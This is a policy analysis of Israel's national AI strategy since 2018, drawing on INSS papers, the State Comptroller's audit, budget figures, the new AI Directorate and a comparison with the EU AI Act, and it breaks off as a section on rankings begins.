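# The Institute for National Security Studies on Israel's National AI Strategy

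## Israel's national AI plans since 2018 and the institute that assesses them

The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) is a policy research institute at Tel Aviv University that studies Israel's national security and proposes policy on it. The university set up its forerunner, the Center for Security Studies, after the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. According to INSS's *Vision and Mission*, some people in and around the university suspected that the war had caught Israel by surprise partly because nobody outside the official establishment had tested the premises behind government policy. In 2006 the center became an external institute of the university, with more control over its finances and administration, and took its present name, according to INSS's own history. It writes for decision makers in government, the defense establishment and private companies, and its staff includes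 academics and people who have served in government, the military and the diplomatic corps.

Since about 2020, INSS researchers have argued that Israel lacks a real national strategy for artificial intelligence. The main writers on the subject are Liran Antebi, Ariel Sobelman, Michael Genkin and Hadas Lorber. INSS papers express their authors' opinions, not the institute's positions. The plans they assess date back to 2018. For most of the early ones, a committee of eminent people asked for billions of shekels, an election or a change of minister intervened, and the government eventually approved a fraction of the money or none.

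### The National Initiative and the Berry committee

In May 2018, on a directive from Benjamin Netanyahu, the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, appointed Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired major general and professor, and Eviatar Matania to lead a national plan. It aimed to put Israel among the world's top five countries in core technologies, including AI and data science. According to Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, an August 2026 critical history of the plans, Netanyahu chose the two men because they had already written a similar plan for cybersecurity. Their project, the National Initiative, drew on 14 professional teams and hundreds of experts who volunteered for about two years. It recommended spending 10 billion shekels (NIS).

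The government never discussed the report. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the country's preparedness by its official government auditor, gives the fullest account of why. A draft of the report reached the prime minister in May 2019 and the final draft reached the head of the National Security Council that December, but ministries and the public did not see it until September 2020. Globes attributes the delay to the repeated election campaigns of the time. The State Comptroller says the head of the council had a duty to carry the process through to a government discussion regardless of elections, and did not do so.

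By then a second body, the TELEM Forum, was also at work. It is a voluntary forum in which Israeli public bodies pool money for research infrastructure too large for any one of them. In February 2020 its chairman appointed a committee under Orna Berry, a former government chief scientist and Google executive, to decide whether AI needed government help. The committee reported in December 2020 and asked for about NIS 5 billion. It called for a national supercomputing center, better software for processing Hebrew and Arabic, and roughly 1,000 scholarships. *National strategies and programs for artificial intelligence* (Goldschmidt, 2024), a review for the Knesset's research center, quotes the committee's finding of a "significant gap" between Israel's advanced AI research and its lack of a government strategy. INSS authors have made much the same complaint since.

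### Two resolutions and a ministry's program

In August 2021 Naftali Bennett's government passed Resolution 212, which began what became the National AI Program. The ministers approved an outline by TELEM, a forum of agencies, and left the forum in charge of the first phase's funding, about NIS 550 million for 2021–2023. They also made the minister of innovation responsible for policy on regulation, data, ethics, international cooperation and the use of AI in civilian public services.

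The ministry tried to lead in July 2022, when its minister, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, launched her own national program, which an inter-ministerial team had drawn up. The ministry published the program in January 2023, just after a new government had taken office, but did not carry it out under its new leadership. The State Comptroller found that the ministry confined itself to particular issues from then on. One was AI regulation, for which the next minister adopted a set of principles in December 2023.

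TELEM's program fared better. In February 2023 the new government passed Resolution 173, which extended it with a second phase of up to NIS 500 million for 2023–2026. But the participating agencies didn't sign the agreement needed to start the phase until September 2024, and they moved its dates to 2024–2027. The State Comptroller estimated that only about 10% of the money would be used in the first two years of the original schedule. When the phase opened, the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced a national AI research institute, "moonshot" projects for science and defense, an army training program to produce hundreds of AI specialists, and competitions to bring AI into ministries and local councils.

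### How the program worked and what it delivered

Five bodies make up TELEM: the Ministry of Finance, the Ministry of Innovation, the Defense Ministry's research directorate, the Planning and Budgeting Committee that funds universities, and the Israel Innovation Authority, the public agency that funds technology research and development. Under Resolution 173, the finance ministry authorized new spending up to the ceiling, and the members were to supply their assigned shares. The members set each body's tasks and budget in a partners' agreement, and each then runs its own part. In the first phase, the defense research directorate was responsible for the Hebrew and Arabic language model and a computing facility for training large models, the Innovation Authority for scientific computing, and the Planning and Budgeting Committee for scholarships and new faculty posts. An administration under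 Ziv Katzir coordinated the program, and a scientific committee under Yoav Shoham, a Stanford AI researcher and cofounder of the Israeli company AI21, advised on allocations. The program excluded military preparations for AI, which the defense bodies handle separately.

Under this arrangement, nobody can order a late member to hurry. Judging by the State Comptroller's figures, this weakness seems to have mattered in the first phase, which ended in December 2023.

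| Part of the first phase | Approved (NIS million) | Realized by end of 2023 (NIS million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 270 | 30 | 11% |
| Hebrew and Arabic language processing | 180 | 138 | 76% |
| Human capital | 62 | 34 | 55% |
| Whole phase | about 550 | 220 | 40% |

Even the 40% figure overstates the program's progress, because it counts signed agreements under which agencies had yet to carry out work worth tens of millions of shekels. The Defense Ministry's research directorate signed one of these, a NIS 37 million contract for the Hebrew and Arabic language model, on 31 December 2023, the last day of the phase. Excluding language processing, the agencies had committed about 22% of the remaining funds. The universities' funder awarded about 50 scholarships, compared with the 1,000 that Berry's committee wanted, and spent none of the roughly NIS 24 million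 set aside for hiring faculty.

Globes writes that the language model project was shelved after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, with millions of shekels already spent. That is hard to reconcile with a contract signed a year later, which the State Comptroller expected to produce a first model by mid-2025. The two accounts may describe different efforts. In August 2026 the government was again looking for someone to build an Israeli model.

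The supercomputer arrived after the audit had closed, so the 11% in the table is a fair measure of the delay but not of the final result. The Innovation Authority sponsored the machine with NIS 160 million. Globes puts its size at about 1,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors in one passage and 4,000 leased processors in another. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the program's official description, reports "impressive achievements" in every area of its work. It also lists shortages of AI faculty, experts and computing power among the country's main problems, the same shortages the first phase was meant to relieve.

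### The State Comptroller's audit

The audit, which the State Comptroller published in November 2024 after fieldwork from June 2023 to March 2024, covers more than slow spending. Its central finding is that six years after the prime minister's directive, Israel still had no long-term national AI strategy that the government had approved and funded. Ministers had approved parts of Berry's plan in two installments, which together came to about a fifth of what Berry's committee had asked for and a tenth of what the National Initiative had. No single body had overall responsibility for drawing up a program, pooling its budgets and checking its progress. TELEM could not take on that role because it was voluntary and had no budgetary authority of its own. The Innovation Ministry could have taken it on, as it should have under Resolution 212.

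The auditors also linked these failures to Israel's fall in international rankings. Israel dropped from 5th to 9th in the Tortoise index of national AI capacity between 2019 and 2024, and from 20th to 30th in the Oxford index of governments' readiness for AI between 2020 and 2023. The auditors were right to attribute the decline only "in part" to the government's conduct, because a country can also lose places when others spend more. The budget figures are much stronger evidence because they compare the government's performance with its own decisions.

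The State Comptroller wanted the Innovation Ministry to finish the program it had begun in 2022 and to lead government policy, with the prime minister supervising through the National Security Council. Regulation also needed attention, because the government as a whole had not approved the ministry's principles. The following year, the government partly followed these recommendations by creating a central body, but it placed that body outside the ministry.

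### The Nagel Committee and the National AI Directorate

Globes reports that TELEM fell out of favor in 2025 with Netanyahu and officials in the finance ministry's Accountant General's office. They and the director general of the Prime Minister's Office decided to found a new directorate and brought in Jacob Nagel, a retired brigadier general and professor, to write its master plan. Katzir and Shoham resigned from their posts in the older program.

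The Nagel Committee reported in August 2025 and proposed spending NIS 25 billion over five years, five times Berry's figure. Of this, NIS 18 billion, or 72%, was for a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia processors, to be ready within two years. The committee proposed NIS 2 billion for bringing researchers back to Israel and developing new ones, and NIS 1 billion for training in high schools and the army. The large share for computing has been disputed. Investment was supposed to start in October 2025.

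The National AI Directorate, a unit of the Prime Minister's Office, started that month. On 12 October Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal to head it. Askal is a reserve brigadier general who had commanded Unit 9900, the army's visual and geospatial intelligence unit. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*, the Directorate began with 20 posts and a set-up budget of NIS 120 million, mostly for 2026.

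Its first substantial decisions came seven months later. On 17 May 2026 the government approved a preliminary work plan. According to Jwire's *Israel launches new AI strategy* (2026), the plan covered academic recruitment, centers for developing AI applications, and access for universities and the public sector to 5,000 advanced processors a year from 2027 to 2032, or 30,000 in all. The ministers approved a wider national plan on 16 June, the date given in Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026). JNS's *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology powerhouse* lists a target of 100,000 processors for research and industry together, a national quantum computer, a national AI institute and a long-term labor market policy.

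Askal presented the details in mid-August, two months before an election. Eighth- and ninth-graders would get 30 hours of AI lessons a year. The Directorate would bring 100 scientists back to Israel, three of whom had agreed so far. It would issue a tender for the quantum computer, with an unknown budget, and said it intended to buy up to 100,000 Nvidia processors over several years at an undisclosed cost. Globes called the plan modest and said it left the largest questions open, including where the supercomputer would be located and whether Israel should have its own language model.

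| Plan | Date | Sum or target proposed | Sum the government approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Initiative (Ben-Israel and Matania) | 2018 – September 2020 | NIS 10 billion | None |
| TELEM committee (Berry) | December 2020 | About NIS 5 billion | About NIS 1 billion, through the two resolutions below |
| Resolution 212, first phase | August 2021 | – | About NIS 550 million |
| Innovation Ministry's program | July 2022 – January 2023 | – | None |
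| Resolution 173, second phase | February 2023 | – | Up to NIS 500 million |
| Nagel Committee | August 2025 | NIS 25 billion over five years | No five-year budget; NIS 3 billion for the Directorate in 2026 |
| Directorate's work plan | May 2026 | 5,000 processors a year, 2027–2032 | Included in the Directorate's budget where funded |
| National plan | June 2026, details in August | 100,000 processors | No itemized budget |

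Globes puts the Directorate's budget for one year at NIS 3 billion, far above the NIS 120 million that The Jerusalem Post reports. The smaller sum most likely pays for setting up the Directorate and the larger one for the programs it runs. Globes adds that some of the money had first been approved for the universities' funder, and that the finance ministry then reduced a planned increase to NIS 1 billion, so it is unclear how much of the NIS 3 billion is new. Still, if the figure is roughly right, the Directorate has about three times as much for one year as TELEM's program received for seven, and "modest" describes its published projects better than its budget. It is uncertain whether the Directorate can spend the money, given what happened to the first phase.

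The Directorate has not ended the problem of divided responsibility either. TELEM and its members still exist, and both they and the Directorate are involved in buying processors. The government had said that the Innovation Authority would lead on quantum computing, and the authority had already issued its own call for a quantum computer by 2029, with NIS 100 million for 2026. The Directorate published a separate tender anyway. Within the finance ministry, the Accountant General's office helps to steer the Directorate, while the Budget Department doubts its plans. Much of this criticism reached Globes from unnamed people in industry and government, some of whom presumably lost influence when the Directorate was set up, but the two competing quantum tenders are on the public record.

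On 9 November 2026 the Directorate opened the National Institute for Impact Oriented AI, apparently the one promised in the June plan. It is meant to get AI into practical use on nine national challenges, including health and education. According to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026), the first work plan calls for 10 to 14 missions a year, and five of the first ten should reach implementation within a year. Outsiders will be able to check this target, whereas most earlier Israeli AI targets were sums of money or places in a ranking.

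### The 2026 election

Netanyahu had lost his majority by the time the institute opened. The parties of his coalition won 53 of the Knesset's 120 seats in the October election, the opposition "block for change" won 48 and the Arab parties won 19, according to the final count in Globes' *Count complete* (2026). On 6 December Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief who leads the Yashar party, told the president that he would present a new government. The Knesset must still approve it, according to CBS News' *Israeli opposition leader Gadi Eisenkot tells president he has formed a new* (2026). The government would rely on Arab parties, and Eisenkot has promised new elections if he cannot broaden it, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026).

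So far the result has brought the Directorate little but uncertainty. Askal has kept working and launching initiatives. Globes had warned in August that the unit had no guarantee of surviving in its present form under the next government. Neither i24NEWS's *Eisenkot seals 'Change Bloc' coalition pacts as emerging cabinet lineup takes shape* (2026) nor a 1 December list from the Russian-language site Israelinfo names a minister for AI or innovation, though both lists were incomplete. Likud, Netanyahu's party, had promised the AI brief to the entrepreneur Oren Dobronsky, but that plan would end if Eisenkot took office.

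Bennett, whom the coalition agreement makes finance minister, is probably the person to watch. His government passed Resolution 212, and The Jerusalem Post's *Naftali Bennett forms AI committee to shape Israel's tech policy* reports that he set up his own AI advisory committee before the election. This shows that he is interested in AI, but not that he has any attachment to a unit that Netanyahu created in his own office and promoted during his campaign.

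When the government last changed, at the turn of 2023, the Innovation Ministry's program ended with its minister's term, while TELEM's program, which five separate bodies ran and partly paid for, won a second phase within two months. This is only one case, but it offers some guidance on the Directorate, which looks more like the ministry's program because it depends on one office and on the interest of whoever holds it. The Directorate's budget and 20 posts give it more weight than the ministry's program had, but a new prime minister could reassign both.

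## What INSS means by a national strategy, and how it would regulate AI

When INSS authors write that Israel has no national AI strategy, they mean that no government has committed itself, across ministries and for several years, to a set of goals and the means of reaching them, not that Israel has no plans or spends no money. *The Artificial Intelligence Challenge*, a Hebrew policy paper by Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin from January 2025, describes such a strategy most fully. It calls on the government to adopt a vision of an Israel built on AI, covering education, jobs, health and defense among other fields. It also calls for binding targets, a multi-year budget, a body with the authority to carry out the strategy, and a national technology law. The targets include a place in the top tier of countries under American chip export rules by the end of 2026 and a fixed amount of computing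 power.

A program, by contrast, funds separate projects. In TELEM's program, the member agencies divided the work among themselves, so work outside their remits could easily be left out. The State Comptroller found, for example, that neither phase dealt with data literacy in schools and that the Ministry of Education was not party to the agreements. A strategy in the INSS sense would start from what the country needs and then assign the work, including to ministries that had not asked for it.

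### Why Israel ended up with a program

The National Initiative of 2018–2020 came close to meeting this definition. It had a vision, a target, a five-year budget and a proposed AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. Its leaders advised the government to reconsider any further spending if it decided not to create the directorate.

Several members of the Initiative's own steering committee disagreed. They came from the Council for Higher Education, the Innovation Authority and the finance ministry's Budget Department, and they said nobody had yet explained why the government needed to intervene in this way. One opponent told an Israeli newspaper that TELEM already allowed the agencies to work together, and that a new body would only conflict with them. Politics also delayed the plan. In June 2019, between two elections, Netanyahu told Isaac Ben-Israel to wait until he had won the second,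 because approving a plan without a budget would achieve nothing.

Orna Berry's committee, which TELEM appointed next, postponed deciding who would manage the program. When the government adopted part of the committee's plan in Resolution 212, it specified that the decision would not reduce the independence of the universities' funder or the Defense Ministry. The agencies that had opposed a directorate kept their powers. They had an interest in that outcome, but their prediction of conflict may still have been right.

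Ben-Israel and Berry later defended the result. At Israel's AI Week in 2022, Ben-Israel said that Israel had done well without a written national defense strategy, and that the looser arrangement made it more agile in new technologies. Berry said the lack of a strategy could be awful, but that Israel could make use of it. They have a point, since any five-year plan from 2020 would have predated ChatGPT. But TELEM's program was not very agile either, since it signed its main language-model contract more than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

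### How the INSS case developed

Liran Antebi made an early, broad case for a national strategy in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel* (2021), INSS's Memorandum 207. The first of its 20 recommendations is a national strategy with a body to manage it, and the second is a multi-year program like the one Israel already had for cybersecurity. Most of the others concern the defense establishment. Antebi wanted its organizations to share knowledge and define common roles and training to avoid duplicating each other's work. She also wanted national infrastructure for classified data, which often cannot go on commercial systems, and more joint research with other countries.

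The comparison with cybersecurity has a weakness that came up at an INSS conference on generative AI in July 2023. According to the INSS summary (2023), participants from industry, universities and the defense sector agreed that the army leads Israel in cybersecurity but trails private companies in AI. Tamir Hayman, who runs the institute, concluded that the army could not solve the problem alone and that the state had to step in. He may be right, but an AI strategy has to direct or persuade companies that know more than the state does, whereas in cybersecurity the state already had most of the expertise it was organizing.

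Participants at the conference also reported a "clear lack of coordination" and called for government appointments, citing the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. They said that without a civilian leader, the Defense Ministry had become the main source of money and management, and other fields were falling behind. One proposal was a kind of Manhattan Project, in which the state would recruit experts to develop AI as well as write policy. The participants worked in the field, and some would presumably gain from more public spending. Their opinions are reasonable evidence that the agencies were not working together, but weaker evidence of the harm this caused.

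The economic argument came in January 2024 from Sobelman and T.Z. (2024), in *National Technology Plan in Israel*, INSS's Memorandum 229. It is mainly about chips, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Since the 1980s the Israeli state has subsidized research and left investors to choose what to build. This suited software, which needs little capital.
2. Most of high tech, including AI, now depends on advanced hardware. Other governments have begun to subsidize its production and restrict its trade. The United States set aside $278.2 billion over ten years, $52 billion of it for chip factories, and the European Union about €43 billion for chips.
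3. If Israel stays out, its companies will become less competitive and may lose their supply of chips.
4. The state should therefore set long-term goals and steer investment toward them.

Sobelman and T.Z. would give this job to the Innovation Authority, with more money and power. They complain that its investment arm works like a venture capital fund, choosing companies by their expected returns. They argue that a state must guarantee a basic supply of chips, just as it must for fuel and wheat. They acknowledge that their plan would limit the private sector in ways that resemble less liberal economies, and that Israel probably couldn't afford it without American, European and other help.

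The third step is the doubtful one, because it is a forecast that investors don't seem to share. Venture investment in Israeli companies reached $15.6 billion in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026). Supply in a crisis is still a concern, though, because a company can attract plenty of investment and still be unable to buy chips.

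A year after the memorandum, Sobelman and Genkin added a demand for a law. Their model is the American CHIPS Act, which they call the gold standard because it combines a vision with multiyear funding for infrastructure, education and research. They say Israel is the last advanced country without a national technology law, and cite the EU, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea as places that have one. Four examples don't show that every other advanced country has such a law, and subsidies for making chips are only part of an AI strategy.

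Israel's own record is a better argument for a law. The Innovation Ministry's 2022 program ended when its minister left, and a law would have been harder to drop. But a law would not necessarily have made the agencies work faster, since TELEM's first phase was slow even with approved funding.

INSS authors have never agreed on who should be in charge. Antebi wanted a managing body, Sobelman and T.Z. wanted a stronger Innovation Authority, and Sobelman and Genkin wanted a dedicated body but left open where in government it would sit. *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee* (Sobelman and Genkin, November 2025) warns that governments are generally bad at allocating resources in competitive fields. That warning is compatible with a national strategy in which the state sets goals and pays while others build and operate, but it gives the state a narrower role than Sobelman had two years earlier.

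### TELEM's answer and the Innovation Authority's rival strategy

TELEM rejected the charge of failure. According to CTech's *Comptroller flags gaps in Israel's national AI program*, it replied to the State Comptroller that the auditors had not considered everything the program had done, and that Israel consistently ranked in the top ten of international AI rankings. Sobelman and Genkin write that the government, through TELEM, continued to insist that the program was adequate and met its goals. They consider the Nagel Committee's August 2025 report the first official admission that the program had failed.

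TELEM's answer doesn't really address the criticism, because a program can reach its own goals in a country that still lacks a strategy, and Israel's place in the rankings owes much to private companies. The Innovation Ministry, a member of TELEM, also weakened the defense when it promised in its own reply to the audit to submit a long-term national plan within months to address the issues the auditors had raised.

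The Innovation Authority's draft of April 2026 is a more serious challenge, because it offers a different strategy. Its principle is that Israel should compete where "excellence outweighs scale" and should not imitate the United States or China. It has four pillars, with targets for the next five years:

- **Applications:** at least ten new "AI-native" companies, each worth over $1 billion.
- **Technology that other AI companies need:** ten new chip-design start-ups and 15 companies with annual revenues of $50 million.
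- **Physical AI, meaning systems that act in the real world, such as robots:** one Israeli company among the world's top three.
- **Alliances:** technology partnerships with at least three members of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains.

The authority agrees with INSS that markets alone won't be enough. It wants the state to open up public data, train workers, secure affordable computing and set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under adapted rules. They disagree about where Israel should focus. Sobelman and Genkin fear that without its own infrastructure Israel will be confined to applications that run on other people's models, but the authority thinks most of the value is going to applications.

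The authority's main evidence is that models are becoming cheap and similar. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. This shows that older capabilities become cheap, but not that a company can do without the newest model or that a foreign supplier will always sell it one. Both sides could be right to some extent, because the authority is arguing about growth and INSS about security. An applications industry can prosper and still be vulnerable if it depends on suppliers who can cut it off.

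The draft is also incomplete by INSS's own definition. It covers high tech but not schools or hospitals as such. It was published for industry to comment on, and its targets describe what the authority calls a desired future. Several of those targets depend on how investors value companies, which no agency controls.

### Does the new Directorate settle the argument?

On paper, the government has now adopted much of what INSS authors asked for.

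| Element | Sobelman and Genkin, January 2025 | Israel in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | AI in every area of national life | National plan presented in August 2026, mostly in general terms |
| Targets | Binding computing target; top export tier by end of 2026 | Up to 100,000 processors within a few years, at an undisclosed cost |
| Money | Multi-year budget | About NIS 3 billion for 2026; no itemized multi-year budget |
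| Responsible body | Dedicated body | National AI Directorate, since October 2025 |
| Legal basis | National technology law | Government decisions |

Since the first audit, the State Comptroller's office has surveyed 70 Israeli public bodies, including most ministries, in a joint project with auditors from 12 European countries. The Jerusalem Post reports that the bodies had 144 AI projects, of which 68% were still in development or at the pilot stage. Only 18% of the bodies had their own AI strategy or policy, and 58% had no dedicated budget for AI projects. When the auditors finished, Israel still had no comprehensive long-term plan, although the government had ordered the creation of the Directorate in September 2025. The survey supports INSS on the need for steady funding, since about 80% of the bodies named a dedicated budget as the help they needed most.

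It is less clear that a central body has improved coordination. The Directorate and the Innovation Authority have each sought bidders for a quantum computer. The authority already had a national quantum plan worth NIS 1.1 billion, and the government was considering another NIS 1.25 billion for it over five years, according to Globes. The Directorate has since named its own effort Project Nexus, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel backs quantum computing, physical AI leadership drive*. Project Nexus aims not to commit to any one type of quantum machine, which might make the two projects complementary, but people in the field told Globes that the confusion was embarrassing potential foreign partners.

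The National Initiative's opponents predicted much the same conflict in 2019, and the Innovation Authority and the Budget Department again oppose a directorate. INSS could answer that its proposal hasn't been properly tested, because the government created a central body without giving it clear authority over the others. I think that answer is fair, but it also makes the proposal harder to achieve, because someone would have to take powers away from agencies that have kept them since 2019.

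### Israel's principles and the EU AI Act

Sobelman and Genkin want the legal and ethical rules for AI to be part of the national technology law they propose. They complain that Israeli officials deal mostly with regulation, ethics and investment in start-ups. Sobelman and Genkin consider this work necessary but don't think it can replace a policy. Other INSS writing is more specific about rules. Antebi recommended safety norms and a code of ethics for the defense establishment, which she hoped civilian bodies would adopt too. She also wanted the state to decide which systems must keep a human supervisor, to follow international conventions and standards, and to review its rules on exporting AI. The 2023 conference advised the government to adopt solutions even if they were incomplete, and to correct them with experience.

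The government took its main step that December, when the innovation minister adopted principles that his ministry had prepared with the Justice Ministry. They leave regulation to each field's existing regulator, which should act when there is a concrete need, match its rules to the level of risk and prefer non-binding tools where suitable. It should also proceed gradually, consult experts and follow leading international rules. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy*, these regulatory principles are accompanied by six ethical ones, adapted from those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The ethical principles include equality, transparency, safety and responsibility. A knowledge center in the ministry is supposed to help the regulators.

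Sobelman and Genkin found that two of the three main international AI indices had mistaken these principles for a formal national policy, although the government as a whole had not approved them.

The EU chose the opposite method, a single binding law for nearly every field.

| | Israel's principles | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Private sector, field by field | Public and private sectors, with military uses exempt |
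| Force | Mostly recommendations to regulators | Law, with fines |
| Risk | Each regulator judges it | The law sets tiers, from banned uses through high-risk systems to those with few or no duties |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators; the center only advises | National authorities and the European Commission |
| Foreign suppliers | No stated reach | Anyone who puts a system on the EU market |

Neither set of rules covers the military systems that most concerned Antebi.

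Israel has no AI statute that would apply to, for example, an Israeli company selling banks a system for judging whether a person will repay a loan. Bank regulators may issue guidance, and the company must comply with existing law, above all on privacy. According to White & Case's *AI Watch*, the privacy regulator published draft guidelines for AI in May 2025, covering consent, transparency and data security.

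If the company sells the same system in Europe, the AI Act classes it as high-risk. The company must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical records, allow human oversight and assess whether the system complies with the law before selling it. It must also have a representative in the EU. Fines for serious breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, which would include many medical devices. The Commission may also limit the duties for some of these products, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). An Israeli maker of software that reads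 X-rays would have longer to prepare than the credit-scoring company.

The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed only some of the rules. The earlier bans and the duties on general-purpose models already apply, and most transparency duties began on 2 August, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. New bans on systems that generate sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent followed on 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

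Israel's light rules therefore do little to help a company that exports to Europe. According to an analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contracts with foreign customers are likely to influence companies more than the Israeli policy itself. The analysis also casts doubt on whether most Israeli regulators have the skills to write AI rules, and whether they will enforce guidance without a specific legal power to do so. The argument for waiting is that a rigid Israeli law could clash with foreign rules that are still changing, and exporters would have to satisfy both. The EU's postponement gives that argument some support.

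Waiting harms Israelis more than exporters. A borrower in Berlin will get protections that a borrower in Haifa may not, even when the same software assesses both. In its response to the Israeli policy paper, Tachlith proposed a middle course, with a national regulator and a single method for all the sectoral regulators. The Israel Tech Policy Institute accepts the flexible approach for now but says Israel should eventually legislate. The principles leave room for a general law if the same problems arise in many fields.

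### Enabling regulation

In *Digital Sovereignty* (2026), an INSS policy paper about control over digital infrastructure, Hadas Lorber calls for "enabling regulation", which would attract investment and speed up construction as well as reduce risk. The state would set stable long-term rules, make large projects easier to finance, give data centers priority on the electricity grid and sometimes invest alongside private companies. A permanent forum of government, defense, industry and academia would keep the rules up to date.

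Most of this concerns buildings, power and capital, and little of it would help someone harmed by unfair credit scoring. Lorber does want Israeli rules aligned with those of friendly jurisdictions such as the United States and the EU. Aligning with both would be difficult, because the State Comptroller presents their approaches as alternatives, with a general law on the European model or rules for particular sectors as in the United States. A state that both invests in data centers and regulates them also has a conflict of interest, which her call for transparency and oversight only partly addresses.

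In February 2026 Israel's Justice Ministry proposed applying consumer, privacy and some other Israeli laws to foreign companies that direct their business at customers in Israel (EBN, *New Bill Proposes to Apply Israeli Law to Foreign Companies*, 2026). The proposal would give Israel some of the reach over foreign suppliers that the EU already has, though it is not specific to AI. In May the government published the *Planning and Building Bill (Amendment No. 168)* (Reshumot, 2026), which would define AI server farms in planning law. This is close to what Lorber had recommended.

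The electricity regulator stopped approving grid connections for data centers for four months while it reconsidered its policy. Globes reported in August that this had frozen dozens of planned server farms, and that the Directorate was trying to negotiate new criteria. Lorber had warned in February that poor coordination among energy, planning and finance regulators was delaying such projects.

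## Rankings and computing power as measures of success

Israeli officials and their critics have mostly judged the country's AI policy by its place in international rankings and its computing power. Sobelman and Genkin relied on both measures in January 2025. By November, they had turned against the rankings and against the largest purchase of computing power that an Israeli committee had ever proposed.

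### The case for a national compute target

In their January paper, Sobelman and Genkin start from a puzzle. The organization Start-Up Nation Central had just placed Israel in the world's top ten for business investment in AI, yet Israel was slipping in broader AI indices. They explain the gap, and draw a policy from it, in four steps:

1. AI needs far more calculation than earlier software did, so a country that wants its own AI industry first needs a great many specialized chips.
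2. Private investors in Israel mostly back applications that run on models foreign companies own. Their money raises the investment figures but buys few chips.
3. Those applications still need compute, which their makers rent from foreign cloud companies. Without enough compute at home, Israel's industry will stay largely confined to applications.
4. The state should therefore set a national target for compute and make sure the country reaches it, as it does for electricity.

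The comparison with electricity is a good argument for planning but a weaker one for state ownership, since private companies also build power stations in Israel. The second step, an observation about where investors were putting their money in 2024, is now the most outdated.

### How large the target was

Sobelman and Genkin wanted enough computing power to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in three months. They estimated that this would take 1,289 petaflops (one petaflops is 10^15 operations a second) and cost about NIS 4 billion. The target is 304.5 million in Total Processing Performance (TPP), the unit that US export rules use.

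The state was planning something much smaller. Its supercomputer tender had a budget of NIS 290 million, and the institute's paper estimates that about NIS 200 million of that could go on chips. That would buy about 1,500 of Nvidia's H200 processors and provide 99 petaflops, enough to rank 13th among the world's supercomputers. With the chips Israel could get at the time, the supercomputer would have had 40.3 petaflops and ranked 35th.

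The paper does not give the larger target as a number of chips, but there are two ways to work it out:

- **From petaflops:** 99 petaflops from 1,500 chips is 66 teraflops each, close to the 67 teraflops that Nvidia lists for the H200 in 64-bit arithmetic. At 67 teraflops a chip, 1,289 petaflops takes about 19,200 chips.
- **From TPP:** this unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,830. Dividing 304.5 million by that also gives about 19,200 chips.

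So the target is consistent, although 64-bit petaflops are an odd unit for it. Scientific simulations need that precision, but AI training uses shorter numbers, which the same chips process roughly 15 times faster. Training a model in three months is also realistic, at least for the models of 2024. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 31 million H100 hours, which would be about 67 days on 19,200 H200s, since the two chips have the same arithmetic speed.

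The cost is more doubtful. At the paper's assumed price for the state's machine, 19,200 chips would cost about NIS 2.6 billion, or nearly two-thirds of the NIS 4 billion. But according to the paper, chips normally account for about 30% of the cost of a data center, which would bring the whole project to about NIS 8.5 billion. The lower figure seems to be based on the assumption that most of the buildings, power supply and staff already exist, as they did for the tender.

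They also describe NIS 4 billion as about half a percent of national product, but Israel's economy was worth about NIS 2 trillion in 2024, so the right figure is about 0.2%. The error makes their proposal look more expensive than it was.

A bigger difficulty is that the target would keep rising. Sobelman and Genkin cite an estimate that the compute needed to train frontier models grows fourfold a year. A machine that could train one in three months in January 2025 would need a year to train its successor in January 2026, and four years to train the next in January 2027. They expected that meeting the target would put Israel in a leading position by the end of 2027, but wrote that the spending needed to stay there would then rise to as much as about 1.75% of national product, or NIS 35 billion in a NIS 2 trillion economy. That is more than the Nagel Committee later requested for its entire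 five-year plan.

The paper also relied on an American export limit that was soon withdrawn. Days before it came out, Joe Biden's administration announced rules that would cap Israel and other second-tier countries at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H200s. Sobelman and Genkin kept their compute target below half the cap. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rules. This made Sobelman and Genkin's goal of joining the top tier moot, but their compute target did not depend on that goal.

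In their November article, Sobelman and Genkin describe the earlier recommendation as a supercomputer with "at least 40,000 processing units" by 2027. That number does not appear in the January paper, and it is about twice the 19,200 that the paper's figures imply. They may have allowed for two more years of growth, but they don't explain the change. It matters for judging the Nagel Committee's figure of 60,000 processors, which is 1.5 times the November number and about three times the January one.

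### How the indices rank Israel

The Nagel Committee wanted Israel to rank among the top five countries in Tortoise Media's Global AI Index and to rise about ten places in Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. Sobelman and Genkin examined both indices in detail, along with Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool.

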